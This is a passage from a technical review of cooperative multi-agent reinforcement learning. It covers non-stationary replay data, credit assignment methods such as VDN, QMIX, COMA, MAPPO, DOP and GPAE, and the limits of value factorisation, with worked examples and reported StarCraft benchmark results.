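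The tests used battles in the original StarCraft, with three marines against three or five against five. Each agent controlled one marine, saw only the area around it, and chose whether to move, attack or stop. The team earned reward for damaging the enemy, plus a final reward equal to the team's remaining health. Training lasted 2,500 episodes, with ε falling from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500. Foerster and colleagues ran every method with a feed-forward network, which uses only the current observation, and with a recurrent one, which keeps a memory of the episode so far.

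Agents without replay did poorly throughout, and in every setting they did worse than agents with plain replay, even though plain replay included outdated transitions. Once ε was small, the agents without replay overfitted to their own greedy play. When an exploratory move then took them to an unusual state, they relied on Q-values that had gone many updates without correction.

Fingerprints greatly improved the feed-forward agents in both battles. Importance weights helped these agents only slightly, and using both methods together worked no better than fingerprints alone. As ε fell, most weights dropped to about ε or below, so only a few transitions contributed much to learning.

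With recurrent networks, neither remedy helped in the smaller battle, although fingerprints still improved results in the larger one. Foerster and colleagues attributed the lack of benefit to information already in the episodes, since a run of seemingly random moves suggests that the data come from early in training. Even without fingerprints, a linear model could predict the exploration rate ε fairly well from the recurrent network's internal state halfway through an episode, so the agents could partly infer the age of the data on their own.

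These results partly support the explanation. Fingerprints add only information about when the data were collected, so the gains from them show that outdated data do harm. But plain replay still beat no replay, so in these battles the benefit of varied data outweighed the harm from outdated data. The experiment also covers only two small battles and independent learners, while most of the off-policy methods in the later benchmarks train with global information.

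Fingerprints remain a standard recommendation, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that they can record the policy version. However, they do not help with every kind of outdated data. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers training in which a language model adjusts the reward function as the agents learn. Stored transitions then carry rewards from an earlier objective, even if no teammate has changed. Importance weights for the teammates' actions would not correct those rewards.

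### Recording every agent's action

Another remedy is to record what the teammates did. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, gave this as a primary motivation for MADDPG, whose joint Q-function takes every agent's action as input. Their argument is that for any two sets of policies π and π′,

P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ, π₁, …, πₙ) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ, π′₁, …, π′ₙ)

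Once the joint action is known, the next state doesn't depend on the policies that produced it. In the matching game, the joint Q-function is 1 for (A, A) and (B, B) and 0 for the other two joint actions. Old and new data agree on all four values, so the learner can use the whole buffer without reweighting it.

To choose an action, the agent still has to combine these four values with the teammate's current policy, which gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. In longer tasks, the TD target also depends on the actions that the teammates would take in the next state. MADDPG takes these from slowly updated copies of their current policies, although its policy updates still use recorded teammate actions. If the policies are not available, each agent can estimate them from the newest samples in the buffer. On one communication task, Lowe and colleagues found that this worked as well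 as using the true policies.

The argument also requires the full state. If the joint Q-function receives only the agents' current observations, the probabilities of the hidden states given those observations again depend on the policies. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends using each agent's history as input instead. The argument holds again if the input is the joint history of all observations and actions, because the policies can influence the state only through actions already in that history.

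Returns that look several steps ahead bring the old policies back in, because the Q-function takes only the first recorded joint action as input. Recent methods reduce the influence of the later steps in different ways:

- *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (2025) uses "tree backup", which multiplies each later step by the probability that the current team would choose the recorded joint action.
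- *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) uses "Retrace", which multiplies it by the ratio of the current probability to the old one, with an upper limit of 1.

Suppose five agents would each repeat their recorded action with probability 0.8, the same as when they collected the data. Tree backup multiplies the weight of each further step by 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so only 3.5% of the weight remains after three steps, even though the data is still current. Retrace keeps the full weight. But if each probability has since fallen from 0.8 to 0.4, Retrace multiplies the weight by 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03 at every step, so in a team, modest changes by each agent are enough to cut multi-step returns short.

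VDN and QMIX, which use value factorisation, also learn from recorded joint actions, so they avoid much of the problem that independent Q-learners have. Experience recorded before teammates changed their policies therefore cannot fully explain the weak results of VDN and QMIX.

### On-policy learners face the same changes

In independent PPO, as in independent Q-learning, each agent ignores its teammates' actions. Cui, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space*, call its good performance very surprising for this reason. On the StarCraft benchmark, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that it did better than independent Q-learning and was generally more stable, so non-stationarity by itself evidently does not rule out good results.

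PPO and replay-based methods differ in how far teammates can change before the data are replaced. If PPO's clipping kept every action probability between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value, a teammate in the matching game that chose B 10% of the time could choose it at most 12% of the time after one update. The agent's estimate for B would then be off by at most 0.02, compared with 0.4 with the half-old replay buffer. The full reversal from 10% to 90% would take at least 17 batches.

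Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, turned this intuition into a proof. They split the shift in an agent's transition probabilities into a part due to its own policy update and a part due to the other agents' updates. The standard guarantee that a small enough PPO-style update improves the policy covers only the agent's own part. Their new bound restores a guarantee by limiting the changes of all the agents together. The expected improvement in agent k's return is at least

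1/(1 − γ) × [ U − 2Nγξα / (1 − γ) ]

Here U is the improvement predicted from the collected data, N is the number of agents and ξ is the largest possible advantage. α is the sum of how far each agent's policy has moved, measured by total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities).

If every agent's policy changes by the same amount, α grows in proportion to N, so the subtracted term grows with N². Going from three agents to ten makes it about eleven times larger. To keep the guarantee, each agent must change less as the team grows, so the clipping range should become narrower. In their StarCraft experiments, Sun and colleagues found that the best clipping range was highly sensitive to the number of agents. IPPO and MAPPO performed about equally well, and they took this as a sign that limiting the policy changes matters more than how the value function is trained.

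The bound may explain why clipping helps in teams, but it does not show that replay causes Q-learning's difficulties. A Q-learner's greedy policy can switch completely when two Q-values swap order, so teammates' behavior may change abruptly even if every agent learns only from fresh data.

Fresh data are not sufficient either. Lowe and colleagues tested several methods on a task in which a speaker has to tell a listener which of three coloured landmarks to approach. After 25,000 episodes, the listener reached the right one in the following share of trials:

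| Method | Learns from | Target reached |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Replay buffer, all agents' actions | 84.0% |
| DDPG | Replay buffer, own actions | 32.0% |
| DQN | Replay buffer, own actions | 24.8% |
| TRPO, a predecessor of PPO | Fresh data | 20.6% |
| Actor-critic | Fresh data | 17.2% |
| REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient | Fresh data | 13.6% |

The on-policy methods did slightly worse than DQN and DDPG, which suggests that outdated data was not the main obstacle. MADDPG succeeded with a buffer of a million transitions, but its joint Q-function also received information that a single agent lacks, so the result does not isolate the benefit of stationary transitions.

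Lowe and colleagues suspected that the independent methods lacked a consistent learning signal. Even when the speaker gives the right message, it is penalised if the listener goes the wrong way. On-policy learning can still work on such tasks, as MAPPO's later results in the particle worlds show.

### Shorter buffers

The simplest way to avoid outdated data is to discard them sooner. Hu and colleagues found that QMIX learned more stably with a buffer of 5,000 episodes than with one of 20,000, and they recommend small buffers for teams. They attribute the difference to the distribution of samples changing faster when there are many joint actions. They also point out that λ-returns need importance weights when the data come from a very different policy, and that these weights are hard to calculate for teams. Both reasons apply even though QMIX records the joint action.

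A larger buffer sometimes works better. *FM3Q* (2024) tested a Q-learning method for games between two opposing teams. Small buffers made learning unstable, while larger ones produced new policies that beat the older ones more often and by a wider margin. Old experience with opponents can remain useful because they may return to a strategy they had abandoned. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player that forgets how to beat rock becomes vulnerable to it again. Teammates that improve together have less reason to return to their old mistakes, so old experience with them is less likely to stay useful.

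Single-agent experiments allow a cleaner test, because the experimenter controls when the environment changes. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024), a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk on a floor whose friction switched between high and low every two million steps. The off-policy method SAC ran 60 times at each buffer size, from one transition to one million. A smaller buffer reduced some of the harm from these switches, but the benefit did not grow steadily as the buffer shrank. No size matched the recovery of Stream-AC, a method that learns from each transition as it arrives. Part of SAC's difficulty with change must therefore come from something other than old data.

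Between keeping everything and discarding early, a learner can sample recent data more often:

- *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that this helps most when the learner replays few transitions per environment step. The sampling should still spread widely over the buffer.
- *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) adjusts the sampling priorities when the environment changes. It reports an 11.54% improvement over the best earlier replay methods on four simulated-robot tasks.

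Neither result comes from a team of learners, whose environment changes a little with every update and in response to the agent's own behaviour.

*Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) tested the effect of old data more directly by training teams of language models on preference data, meaning pairs of outputs in which one is preferred. It used MARLHF, which first trains a model to predict rewards, and MADPO, which trains the agents on the preferences directly. Using data from earlier iterations lowered the performance of both methods on the two benchmarks tested.

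The same study also mixed data of all ages, using a factor λ to reduce the weight of older data. With λ = 0 only current data counted, and with λ = 1 all data counted equally. MARLHF did best with λ above 0.5 in all four domains, while MADPO usually did best between 0 and 0.2. The paper suggests that a reward model benefits from varied examples and MADPO from a high share of good ones. It attributes the drop in performance with older data to the lower quality of those data, since the earlier models were weaker. This would also happen with a single agent, so the experiment does not show how much of the harm came from changes in teammates.

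### Aligned buffers and lenient updates

Independent learners can also fail because they replay different memories. In the matching game, one agent's random batch might contain mostly successes with A and the other's mostly successes with B. The first agent then learns to choose A and the second B, so they fail to match. Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, avoid this with concurrent replay, in which all agents draw the same episodes and time steps from their separate buffers. The agents only need to agree on a random seed before training. If the shared batch contains six successes with A and four with B, both agents lean towards A.

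Concurrent replay aligns the agents' errors but does not make the data newer. The evidence that it helps is also indirect. Omidshafiei and colleagues combined it with hysteretic learning, which uses a smaller learning rate for updates that lower a Q-value, and trained agents to capture moving targets simultaneously. On an 8 × 8 grid with one target, agents with hysteresis earned 0.76 on average and agents without it earned 0.05. This comparison measures the benefit of hysteresis, and no experiment in the paper removes concurrent replay alone.

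*Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer et al., 2017) attaches a leniency value to each stored transition. This value is high when the agent has rarely tried that action in similar situations, and it sets the probability that the agent ignores the transition if it would lower the Q-value. With a leniency of 0.86, the agent applies only 14% of such updates. Poor results from a teammate's early exploration therefore do little damage later. In a task where two agents carry an object together for random rewards, lenient agents found the best joint policy more often than hysteretic ones.

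Leniency protects against outdated failures but not outdated successes. A fully lenient agent in the matching game would ignore every reward of 0 and value both A and B at 1, even though A now fails 90% of the time.

### Re-running old policies

Policy replay, which Cui and colleagues use in an algorithm with provable guarantees, stores policies instead of transitions. Whenever the agents need to learn, they collect a new dataset. To learn about time step h of an episode, they follow stored policies until they reach that step, then switch to their current policies. The stored policies bring the agents to a wide range of situations, while the actions at step h reflect what the teammates do now. The algorithm stores a new policy only when it would provide enough new information.

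In games with a finite number of states and actions, a related algorithm by Cui and colleagues needs a number of samples that grows with the size of the largest individual action set, not with the number of joint actions. For ten agents with six actions each, those action counts are 6 and about 60 million. The algorithm is guaranteed to find a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint plan from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. In a team, this can still be a poor plan. If matching on A earned a reward of 1 and matching on B earned only 0.5, always choosing B together would still be a coarse correlated equilibrium.

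Policy replay requires more interaction with the environment than a replay buffer does. Renewing a dataset of 100,000 transitions 50 times takes five million steps, while a replay buffer would collect the data once and reuse them. Policy replay preserves the variety that Foerster and colleagues' agents lacked when trained without a buffer, but it loses most of the sample savings that make off-policy learning attractive.

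## One shared reward: working out which agent earned it

Each agent receives the reward that the whole team earned, so it is hard to tell how much each agent's action contributed. This problem, called credit assignment among agents, is separate from non-stationarity. It would still make a team harder to train than a single agent if every teammate stopped learning and the replay buffer never went out of date. It also differs from the older reinforcement learning problem of working out which of an agent's earlier actions led to a later reward. TD targets and λ-returns address that older problem, but they don't divide a reward among the agents.

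*COSAC* (2026), which presents a method for teams whose agents act one after another, describes the problem as underdetermined because many ways of dividing credit among the agents are consistent with the same shared reward. Designers can sometimes avoid this by giving each agent its own reward. But *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) warns that individual rewards often fail to encourage agents to make sacrifices for the team. Most methods therefore keep the shared reward and let the learning algorithm divide the credit.

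### The noise that teammates add

Suppose n agents play a one-step game in which each flips a fair coin and adds 0 or 1 to the team reward. The policies never change and no reward arrives late, so the only difficulty is credit assignment. An agent that adds 1 instead of 0 raises the team reward by exactly 1. Each teammate's flip has a variance of 1/4, so the teammates together add noise with variance (n − 1)/4. The standard deviation of this noise is 0.5 with two agents. With 27 agents it is about 2.55, more than twice the effect of the agent's own choice.

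An independent learner could compare its average reward after choosing 1 with its average after choosing 0. It needs 8(n − 1) plays of each action to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.25. That is 8 plays of each action with two agents and 208 with 27.

A policy-gradient learner has the same problem. With 27 agents, the expected team reward is 13.5. If an agent chooses 1 and ten of its teammates do too, the reward is 11 and the advantage is −2.5, so the update makes the better choice less likely. The advantage has the wrong sign in 42% of the plays where the agent chooses 1. With two agents this never happens, because the reward is then 1 or 2 and the expected reward is 1. These errors average out over many plays, so the shared signal is noisy but not biased.

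### VDN: one error for a sum of utilities

VDN comes from Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. It estimates the joint Q-function as a sum of utilities:

Q_tot = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(oₙ, aₙ)

In practice, each utility takes its agent's whole observation history as input. No utility has its own reward, so training computes one joint TD error, e = r + γ max Q_tot(next) − Q_tot, and backpropagates it to each utility, multiplied by the derivative ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ. When Q_tot is the sum of the utilities, this derivative is 1, so every utility receives the same error.

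Updating both agents with the same error can still separate their contributions because their actions vary from play to play. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 by coin flip, all utilities start at 0 and the step size is 0.1. Agent 1 plays 1, agent 2 plays 0 and the team earns 1. The error is 1, so Q₁(1) and Q₂(0) both rise to 0.1, although agent 2 contributed nothing. Next, both agents play 0 and earn 0. The prediction is now 0.1, so the error is −0.1, which lowers Q₂(0) to 0.09 and Q₁(0) to −0.01. Over many plays, each agent's value for playing 1 settles 1 above its value for playing 0.

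The sum also removes the noise, because each agent's utility accounts for its own part of the reward and teammates' luck no longer looks like randomness. With 27 coin-flippers, the sum has only 28 independent unknowns (a base level and one difference per agent). As few as 28 sufficiently varied plays determine them exactly, while an independent learner needs 416 for a rough estimate.

Sunehag and colleagues compared VDN with independent learners and with a central learner that picks the joint action. They ran each method ten times for 50,000 episodes on each of seven tasks, which covered three kinds of two-player grid worlds. Versions of VDN did much better than the alternatives. All the methods used DQN-style learning with a replay buffer, so the differences between them do not come from using old data.

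The central learner often produced one active agent and one "lazy" agent. Once one agent had learned something useful, the other's exploration interfered with it and lowered the team reward, so the other was trained to do little. Sunehag and colleagues compare this to a two-player football team in which the weaker player learns not to shoot because its shots usually turn out worse. The problem for independent learners was that they received rewards for events they could not see.

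VDN did not always prevent lazy agents. In the "Fetch" task, two agents carry items back to a drop-off point, and the team earns 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. When the map had a single corridor, VDN with separate networks for the two agents still produced a lazy agent. Sharing weights between the networks solved the problem. In a successful run, each agent's utility rose mainly before its own pick-ups and deliveries, even though the environment gave every reward to the team as a whole.

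### QMIX and the individual-global-max condition

A plain sum weights every utility equally in every state. QMIX lets the weights depend on the state. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combine the utilities with a small mixing network, which in simplified form is

Q_tot = W₂ · ELU(W₁ · q + b₁) + b₂

Here q is the list of utilities. ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and maps negative ones smoothly to values between −1 and 0. Separate networks called hypernetworks take the full state as input and output the weights W₁ and W₂ and the biases b₁ and b₂. QMIX takes the absolute value of the weights so that none is negative, while the biases can have either sign.

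Suppose a mixing network with one hidden unit gives agent 1 a weight of 2 and agent 2 a weight of 0.5 in some state, with an output weight of 1 and no biases. If the utilities are 3 and 1, Q_tot is 6.5. If the TD target is 8.5, the error is 2. The error signal is then 2 × 2 = 4 for agent 1's utility and 2 × 0.5 = 1 for agent 2's. In another state, the hypernetworks may reverse the weights.

*Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) derives from the formula that this flexibility can let overestimation build up. When the input to the ELU is negative, its slope increases with the input, from 0.37 at −1 to 0.90 at −0.1, so a utility that is already too high receives a larger share of the next error. To counter this, the paper adds a penalty on the size of the mixing weights and biases.

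The non-negative weights guarantee the individual-global-max (IGM) condition, which holds if the joint action with the highest Q_tot consists of each agent's own highest-utility action. If the agents switch one by one from any joint action to their highest-utility actions, no switch lowers an agent's utility. Because the weights are non-negative, Q_tot never falls when a utility rises, so the final joint action has at least as high a Q_tot as the first. VDN's sum also guarantees IGM.

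Off-policy learning relies on IGM for two reasons. IGM lets each agent act alone after training, when QMIX discards the mixing network. It also reduces the computation needed to find the maximum in the TD target. With ten agents and six actions each, the search covers only 60 utilities. However, the sums and monotonic mixtures used to guarantee IGM cannot represent some team payoffs.

QMIX may not distinguish finely between agents when it assigns credit. In *Contrastive Identity-Aware Learning for Multi-Agent Value Decomposition*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) define an agent's credit as the derivative ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ. They trained QMIX while randomly shuffling the order in which the agents' utilities entered the mixing network, so the network could not tell which utility belonged to which agent. On two SMAC maps, the shuffled version did about as well as the original, and its credits had a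 similar distribution.

Liu and colleagues conclude that QMIX's credits may be ambiguous, which could make agents behave too much alike. They report better results after adding a training objective that makes each agent's credits over an episode easier to identify. But VDN gives every agent a derivative of 1 and still separates the coin-flippers' contributions, because the utilities contain much of the credit. The shuffling test therefore shows that QMIX did not need agent-specific mixing weights on those two maps, but it does not show that QMIX failed to assign credit.

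### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Policy-gradient methods can correct each agent's advantage directly. An older idea, the difference reward, is the team reward minus the reward the team would have earned if agent i had taken a default action instead. In the coin game, with 0 as the default, this gives each agent exactly its own contribution. But the designer has to choose the default action, and the learner has to rerun the simulation for every agent or estimate what the team would have earned.

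COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), the method of Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, learns a joint Q-function and uses it to answer the same question. Agent i's advantage is

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | oᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, aᵢ′))

The sum runs over the agent's own possible actions aᵢ′ and holds the teammates' actions a₋ᵢ fixed. In the earlier play, where an agent chose 1 and ten of its 26 teammates did the same, the joint Q-value is 11. Averaging over the agent's own coin flip gives 10.5, so the agent's advantage is +0.5, whereas the shared advantage was −2.5. The baseline reduces noise, and it leaves the expected gradient unchanged because it does not depend on the action the agent took.

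To reduce computation, COMA's network takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs one value for each of the agent's own actions, so a single pass produces every value in the formula. COMA is on-policy.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues tested COMA in small battles in the original StarCraft, with 35 training runs per method. One alternative gave each agent a value function that used only that agent's observations. Another used a central state-value function and gave all agents the same advantage, much as MAPPO later did. The table lists average win rates in percent.

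| Battle | Separate value functions | Central value function, shared advantage | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 47 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 67 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 18 | 65 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 36 | 47 |

The last two columns differ in more than how they assign credit, because COMA learns a Q-function and the central alternative learns only V. A closer control learned both functions and used V as the baseline. It scored 4 to 10 points below COMA, and that gap is a fairer measure of what the counterfactual baseline added. Global information added more than that in three of the four battles.

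COMA varies one agent's action at a time, but some rewards depend on several agents acting together. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the team reward as a sum of terms, each depending only on the actions of one group of agents. It calls the group size k the credit assignment level. An agent can belong to groups of several sizes, so a single counterfactual about that agent may miss part of its contribution.

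### MAPPO's shared advantage

MAPPO does not explicitly assign credit to individual agents, and all of them learn from essentially the same advantage. Yu and colleagues gave the value function agent-specific inputs, so the baseline can differ slightly between agents. But those inputs don't include the teammates' actions, so the baseline cannot correct for how good or bad those actions happened to be.

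Hu, Hu and Liao (2021), in *Policy Regularization via Noisy Advantage Values for Cooperative Multi-agent Actor-Critic methods*, explain why training agents on a shared advantage can still work. The expected gradient for agent i averages that advantage over the teammates' actions, and the average depends only on what agent i's own action changes. They call this implicit credit. Few samples give a poor estimate of the average. For example, if one of two distant agents earns a reward, an update from a single sample raises the probability of both agents' actions, although the other agent did not contribute.

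To address this, they added random noise, different for each agent, to either the advantages or the value function's input. On nine of the harder SMAC maps, noisy value inputs raised plain MAPPO's average win rate from 64.9% to 95.5%, about the same as a carefully tuned QMIX. Random noise contains no information about which agent earned a reward, so it must have helped in another way, probably by keeping policies from committing too early to accidental patterns. They also tuned the noise level for each map, and MAPPO with agent-specific value inputs reached 93.4% without any noise. These results suggest that plain MAPPO's weakness had more to do with its value function's inputs and overfitting than with failing to identify which agent earned the reward.

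### Can credit assignment explain the gap?

The benchmarks seem to show the opposite of what we would expect from credit assignment alone. VDN and QMIX have explicit mechanisms for assigning credit and PPO has almost none, so PPO should do worst as teams grow. COMA, which has the most direct mechanism, also does worse than MAPPO in later tests.

Credit assignment can explain the gap only if the credit that factorised methods learn from replayed data is wrong in a way that more of the same data does not correct. PPO's credit is noisy but right on average for the team's current behaviour, and larger batches reduce the noise.

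Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, provide the theory behind such a premise. They assume that each agent can infer the state from its observation and that the agents chose their recorded actions independently. Under these conditions, a round of fitting VDN's sum to the targets y gives

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[ y | s, aᵢ ] − (n − 1)/n × E[ y | s ]

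plus a term that does not affect the agent's choice. Both averages run over the teammates' actions in the dataset. In the coin game, the formula gives exactly 1 for choosing 1 and 0 for choosing 0. VDN thus computes a counterfactual credit much like COMA's, but relative to whatever the teammates did when the data were collected.

In the coin game, it does not matter which policies produced the data, because an agent's contribution is the same whatever its teammates do. It does matter when two agents can lift a box and the team earns 1 if both lift, −1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. In the stored data, the teammate lifted 20% of the time, so lifting earned −0.6 on average and not lifting earned −0.2, which gives lifting a credit of −0.4. If the teammate now lifts 90% of the time, the averages are 0.8 and −0.9 and the credit is +1.7, so the stored data give credit with the wrong sign.

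A joint Q-function with a separate value for each joint action would avoid this problem, as in the matching game. A sum of utilities cannot represent these four payoffs, so fitting one gives averages that depend on the data.

Repeated bootstrapping can also make learning diverge. Wang, Ren and colleagues constructed a game with two agents, two states and two actions in which VDN-style learning from uniformly random data diverges from any starting point if γ is above 0.8. Learning was stable when they kept collecting new data with a nearly greedy policy (ε of 0.1 or 0.01). They also proved that with a small enough ε, on-policy training has at least one stable solution that gives the best policy, although training is not guaranteed to reach it from every starting point.

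This supports the premise for VDN, but not for off-policy learning in general. The same analysis shows that a method able to represent every Q-function that satisfies IGM converges from any dataset that covers all joint actions. The problem comes from combining old data with a restricted function class. The theory also doesn't establish how large the error is on a nearly monotonic benchmark such as SMAC.

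### DOP: a factorised critic for policy gradients

A method could try to combine old data and per-agent credit with PPO-style policies, but the product of importance weights is again the obstacle. *COSAC* notes that when a team updates its agents one after another, the variance of these importance-weight corrections grows exponentially with the number of agents already updated.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *DOP*, avoid the weights by factorising the critic, the value function that trains the policies:

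Q_tot = k₁ Q₁(a₁) + … + kₙ Qₙ(aₙ) + b

The weights kᵢ are non-negative, and both kᵢ and Qᵢ depend on the agents' histories. DOP (decomposed off-policy policy gradients) trains this critic on stored data with tree backup, the multi-step correction described earlier. Tree backup needs the expected Q-value under the current policies. With an ordinary joint critic, computing it means summing over every joint action, which takes 20¹⁰ terms, or about ten trillion, on the SMAC map MMM. Because DOP's critic is a weighted sum of the Qᵢ, each agent's expectation can be computed separately, which takes only 200 terms.

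Agent i's policy update then uses only kᵢQᵢ, not its teammates' sampled actions. Wang, Han and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a one-step game in which three agents each have 14 actions. One joint action earns 10 and all others earn −10. If the teammates act at random, an agent's correct action earns only 0.1 more than the others on average, while the standard deviation of that action's reward is about 1.4. DOP's estimates of joint values were less accurate than those of COMA and MADDPG, but its gradients had much lower variance and it learned a better policy.

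On SMAC, DOP clearly beat COMA, VDN and QMIX over 12 random seeds. The QMIX baseline used its default settings, which later tuning improved greatly, and DOP predates MAPPO, so these results don't show that it would beat well-configured versions of either. The comparisons between versions of DOP are more informative:

- DOP normally gives equal weight to a loss on stored data and a loss on fresh data. This version and one using only stored data both did much better than one using only fresh data.
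- Training on stored data alone generally needed more samples than the mixture.
- When DOP estimated the expectation from 200 sampled joint actions instead of using the sum, it did worse than the fresh-data version on maps with many agents.

Old data therefore helped, provided that the critic could use them without sampling from a huge set of joint actions.

### The Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimator

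Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization*, keep PPO's clipped policy update and change the advantage. For each agent, their estimator, GPAE, learns a value Vᵢ(s, a₋ᵢ): the expected return given the state and the teammates' current actions, averaged over agent i's own action. The per-agent TD error is

δᵢ = r + γ Vᵢ(s′, a₋ᵢ′) − Vᵢ(s, a₋ᵢ)

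Like PPO's usual estimator, GPAE adds up these errors over later steps, giving later errors less weight. In the coin game, Vᵢ is the teammates' total plus 0.5, so the advantage is +0.5 or −0.5, as with COMA. Unlike COMA, GPAE can use several observed rewards before it relies on the network's estimates, and it doesn't have to learn a value for each of the agent's own actions.

For stored data, GPAE multiplies the weight of each later step by

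c = λ min( 1, ρᵢ × min(η, ρ₋ᵢ) )

where ρᵢ is agent i's importance ratio and ρ₋ᵢ is the product of its teammates' ratios. The constant η is slightly above 1. Suppose ρᵢ is 0.8, ρ₋ᵢ is 3 and λ is 1. Limiting the joint ratio to 1 would give a weight of 1 and hide agent i's own change. With η = 1.05, GPAE gives 0.84. If instead ρᵢ is 1 and ρ₋ᵢ is 0.3, a weight that used only the agent's own ratio would stay at 1, while GPAE lowers it to 0.3 because the teammates no longer behave that way. The weights can still shrink quickly in a large team, but Kim and colleagues use a short replay buffer, which keeps the ratios closer to 1.

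To test credit assignment directly, Kim and colleagues made one of three agents in a small battle stop with a probability of 5% and measured how much lower its advantage was than its teammates'. GPAE produced the largest difference. MAPPO's usual estimator produced none, because it gives every agent the same advantage. COMA separated the agents better than MAPPO but had the lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues attribute this to COMA's one-step estimates, which suggests that accurate values matter at least as much as a separate signal for each agent.

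The main tests used SMAX, a fast reimplementation of SMAC, with ten million steps and five seeds per method. The table gives average win rates in percent.

| Map | MAPPO | GPAE, fresh data | GPAE, stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2.6 | 6.1 | 87.3 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 3.1 | 8.8 | 93.7 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 36.4 | 47.5 | 98.5 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 99.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| SMACv2, 5 units | 75.2 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
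| SMACv2, 10 units | 63.5 | 69.0 | 75.0 |

Per-agent credit added 1 to 11 points with fresh data. Stored data added 51 to 85 points on the first three maps and little on the others. The pattern was similar in continuous control. On a simulated ant with four agents each controlling two joints, the average return was 1,379 for MAPPO, 1,666 for GPAE with fresh data and 3,574 with stored data. Training took at most 6% longer than with MAPPO's usual estimator.

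Kim and colleagues also varied the weights on stored data. On 5m_vs_6m, GPAE won 34.5% of battles with no correction, 44.4% when it limited only the joint ratio, 58.6% when it used only the agent's own ratio and 93.7% with both. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the uncorrected version already won 74.9%, so most of the gain on that map came from data reuse itself. The correction is also sensitive to η. On 5m_vs_6m, raising η from 1.1 to 1.15 cut the win rate from 93.1% to 39.4%.

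These results indicate that per-agent credit from old data can be reliable, at least when the data are only slightly old. It is unclear how much of the benefit depends on per-agent credit, because the main comparison doesn't include a version of MAPPO that reuses the same stored data with a shared advantage.

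## Team payoffs that factored value functions cannot represent

The box-lifting example showed that when a sum of utilities cannot represent the team's payoffs, the credit it gives depends on the data. QMIX can represent more payoffs than VDN, and later methods can represent more still, but there are some payoffs that no method satisfying the IGM condition can represent. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a partial explanation of PPO's strong results.

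### The XOR game

In the XOR game, two agents each choose action 1 or 2. They earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. This is the earlier matching game with one agent's labels swapped. It has two optimal joint actions, (1, 2) and (2, 1).

Under IGM, the best joint actions are the combinations of the agents' own highest-utility actions. Suppose agent 1 has a higher utility for action 1 than for action 2. Every best joint action must have agent 1 playing 1, which excludes (2, 1) even though it earns 1, the same as (1, 2). The same argument applies if agent 2 has a preference. If neither agent has a preference, all four combinations are best and must have the same Q_tot, although two of them earn 0. No utilities and mixing network that satisfy IGM can therefore reproduce this payoff.

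Policies trained by gradient do not need to reproduce it. Let agent 1 choose action 1 with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. The expected reward is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

and its slope with respect to p is 1 − 2q. If q is 0.4, the slope is +0.2, so agent 1 moves towards action 1. Once p exceeds 0.5, the slope for agent 2 is negative, so it moves towards action 2, and the pair ends at (1, 2) with a reward of 1. The gradient vanishes when both probabilities are exactly 0.5, but random variation in the samples pushes the policies off that point. Fu and colleagues prove on this basis that separate policies can learn an optimal solution.

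A shared policy cannot reliably make the two agents choose different actions. Both agents see the same thing and choose action 1 with the same probability α, so their actions differ with probability 2α(1 − α), which is at most 0.5. A shared network can avoid this limit if it also receives the agent's identity as an input, which lets it behave differently for each agent.

### Wrong values and right actions

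A team only needs to choose the best joint action, so an inaccurate Q-function may still be good enough. In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) calculate the best monotonic fit to the matching game with all joint actions weighted equally. The fit gives one of the two successful joint actions its true value of 1 and the other three 1/3 each. Three of the four values are wrong, but the agents still choose a joint action that earns the full reward.

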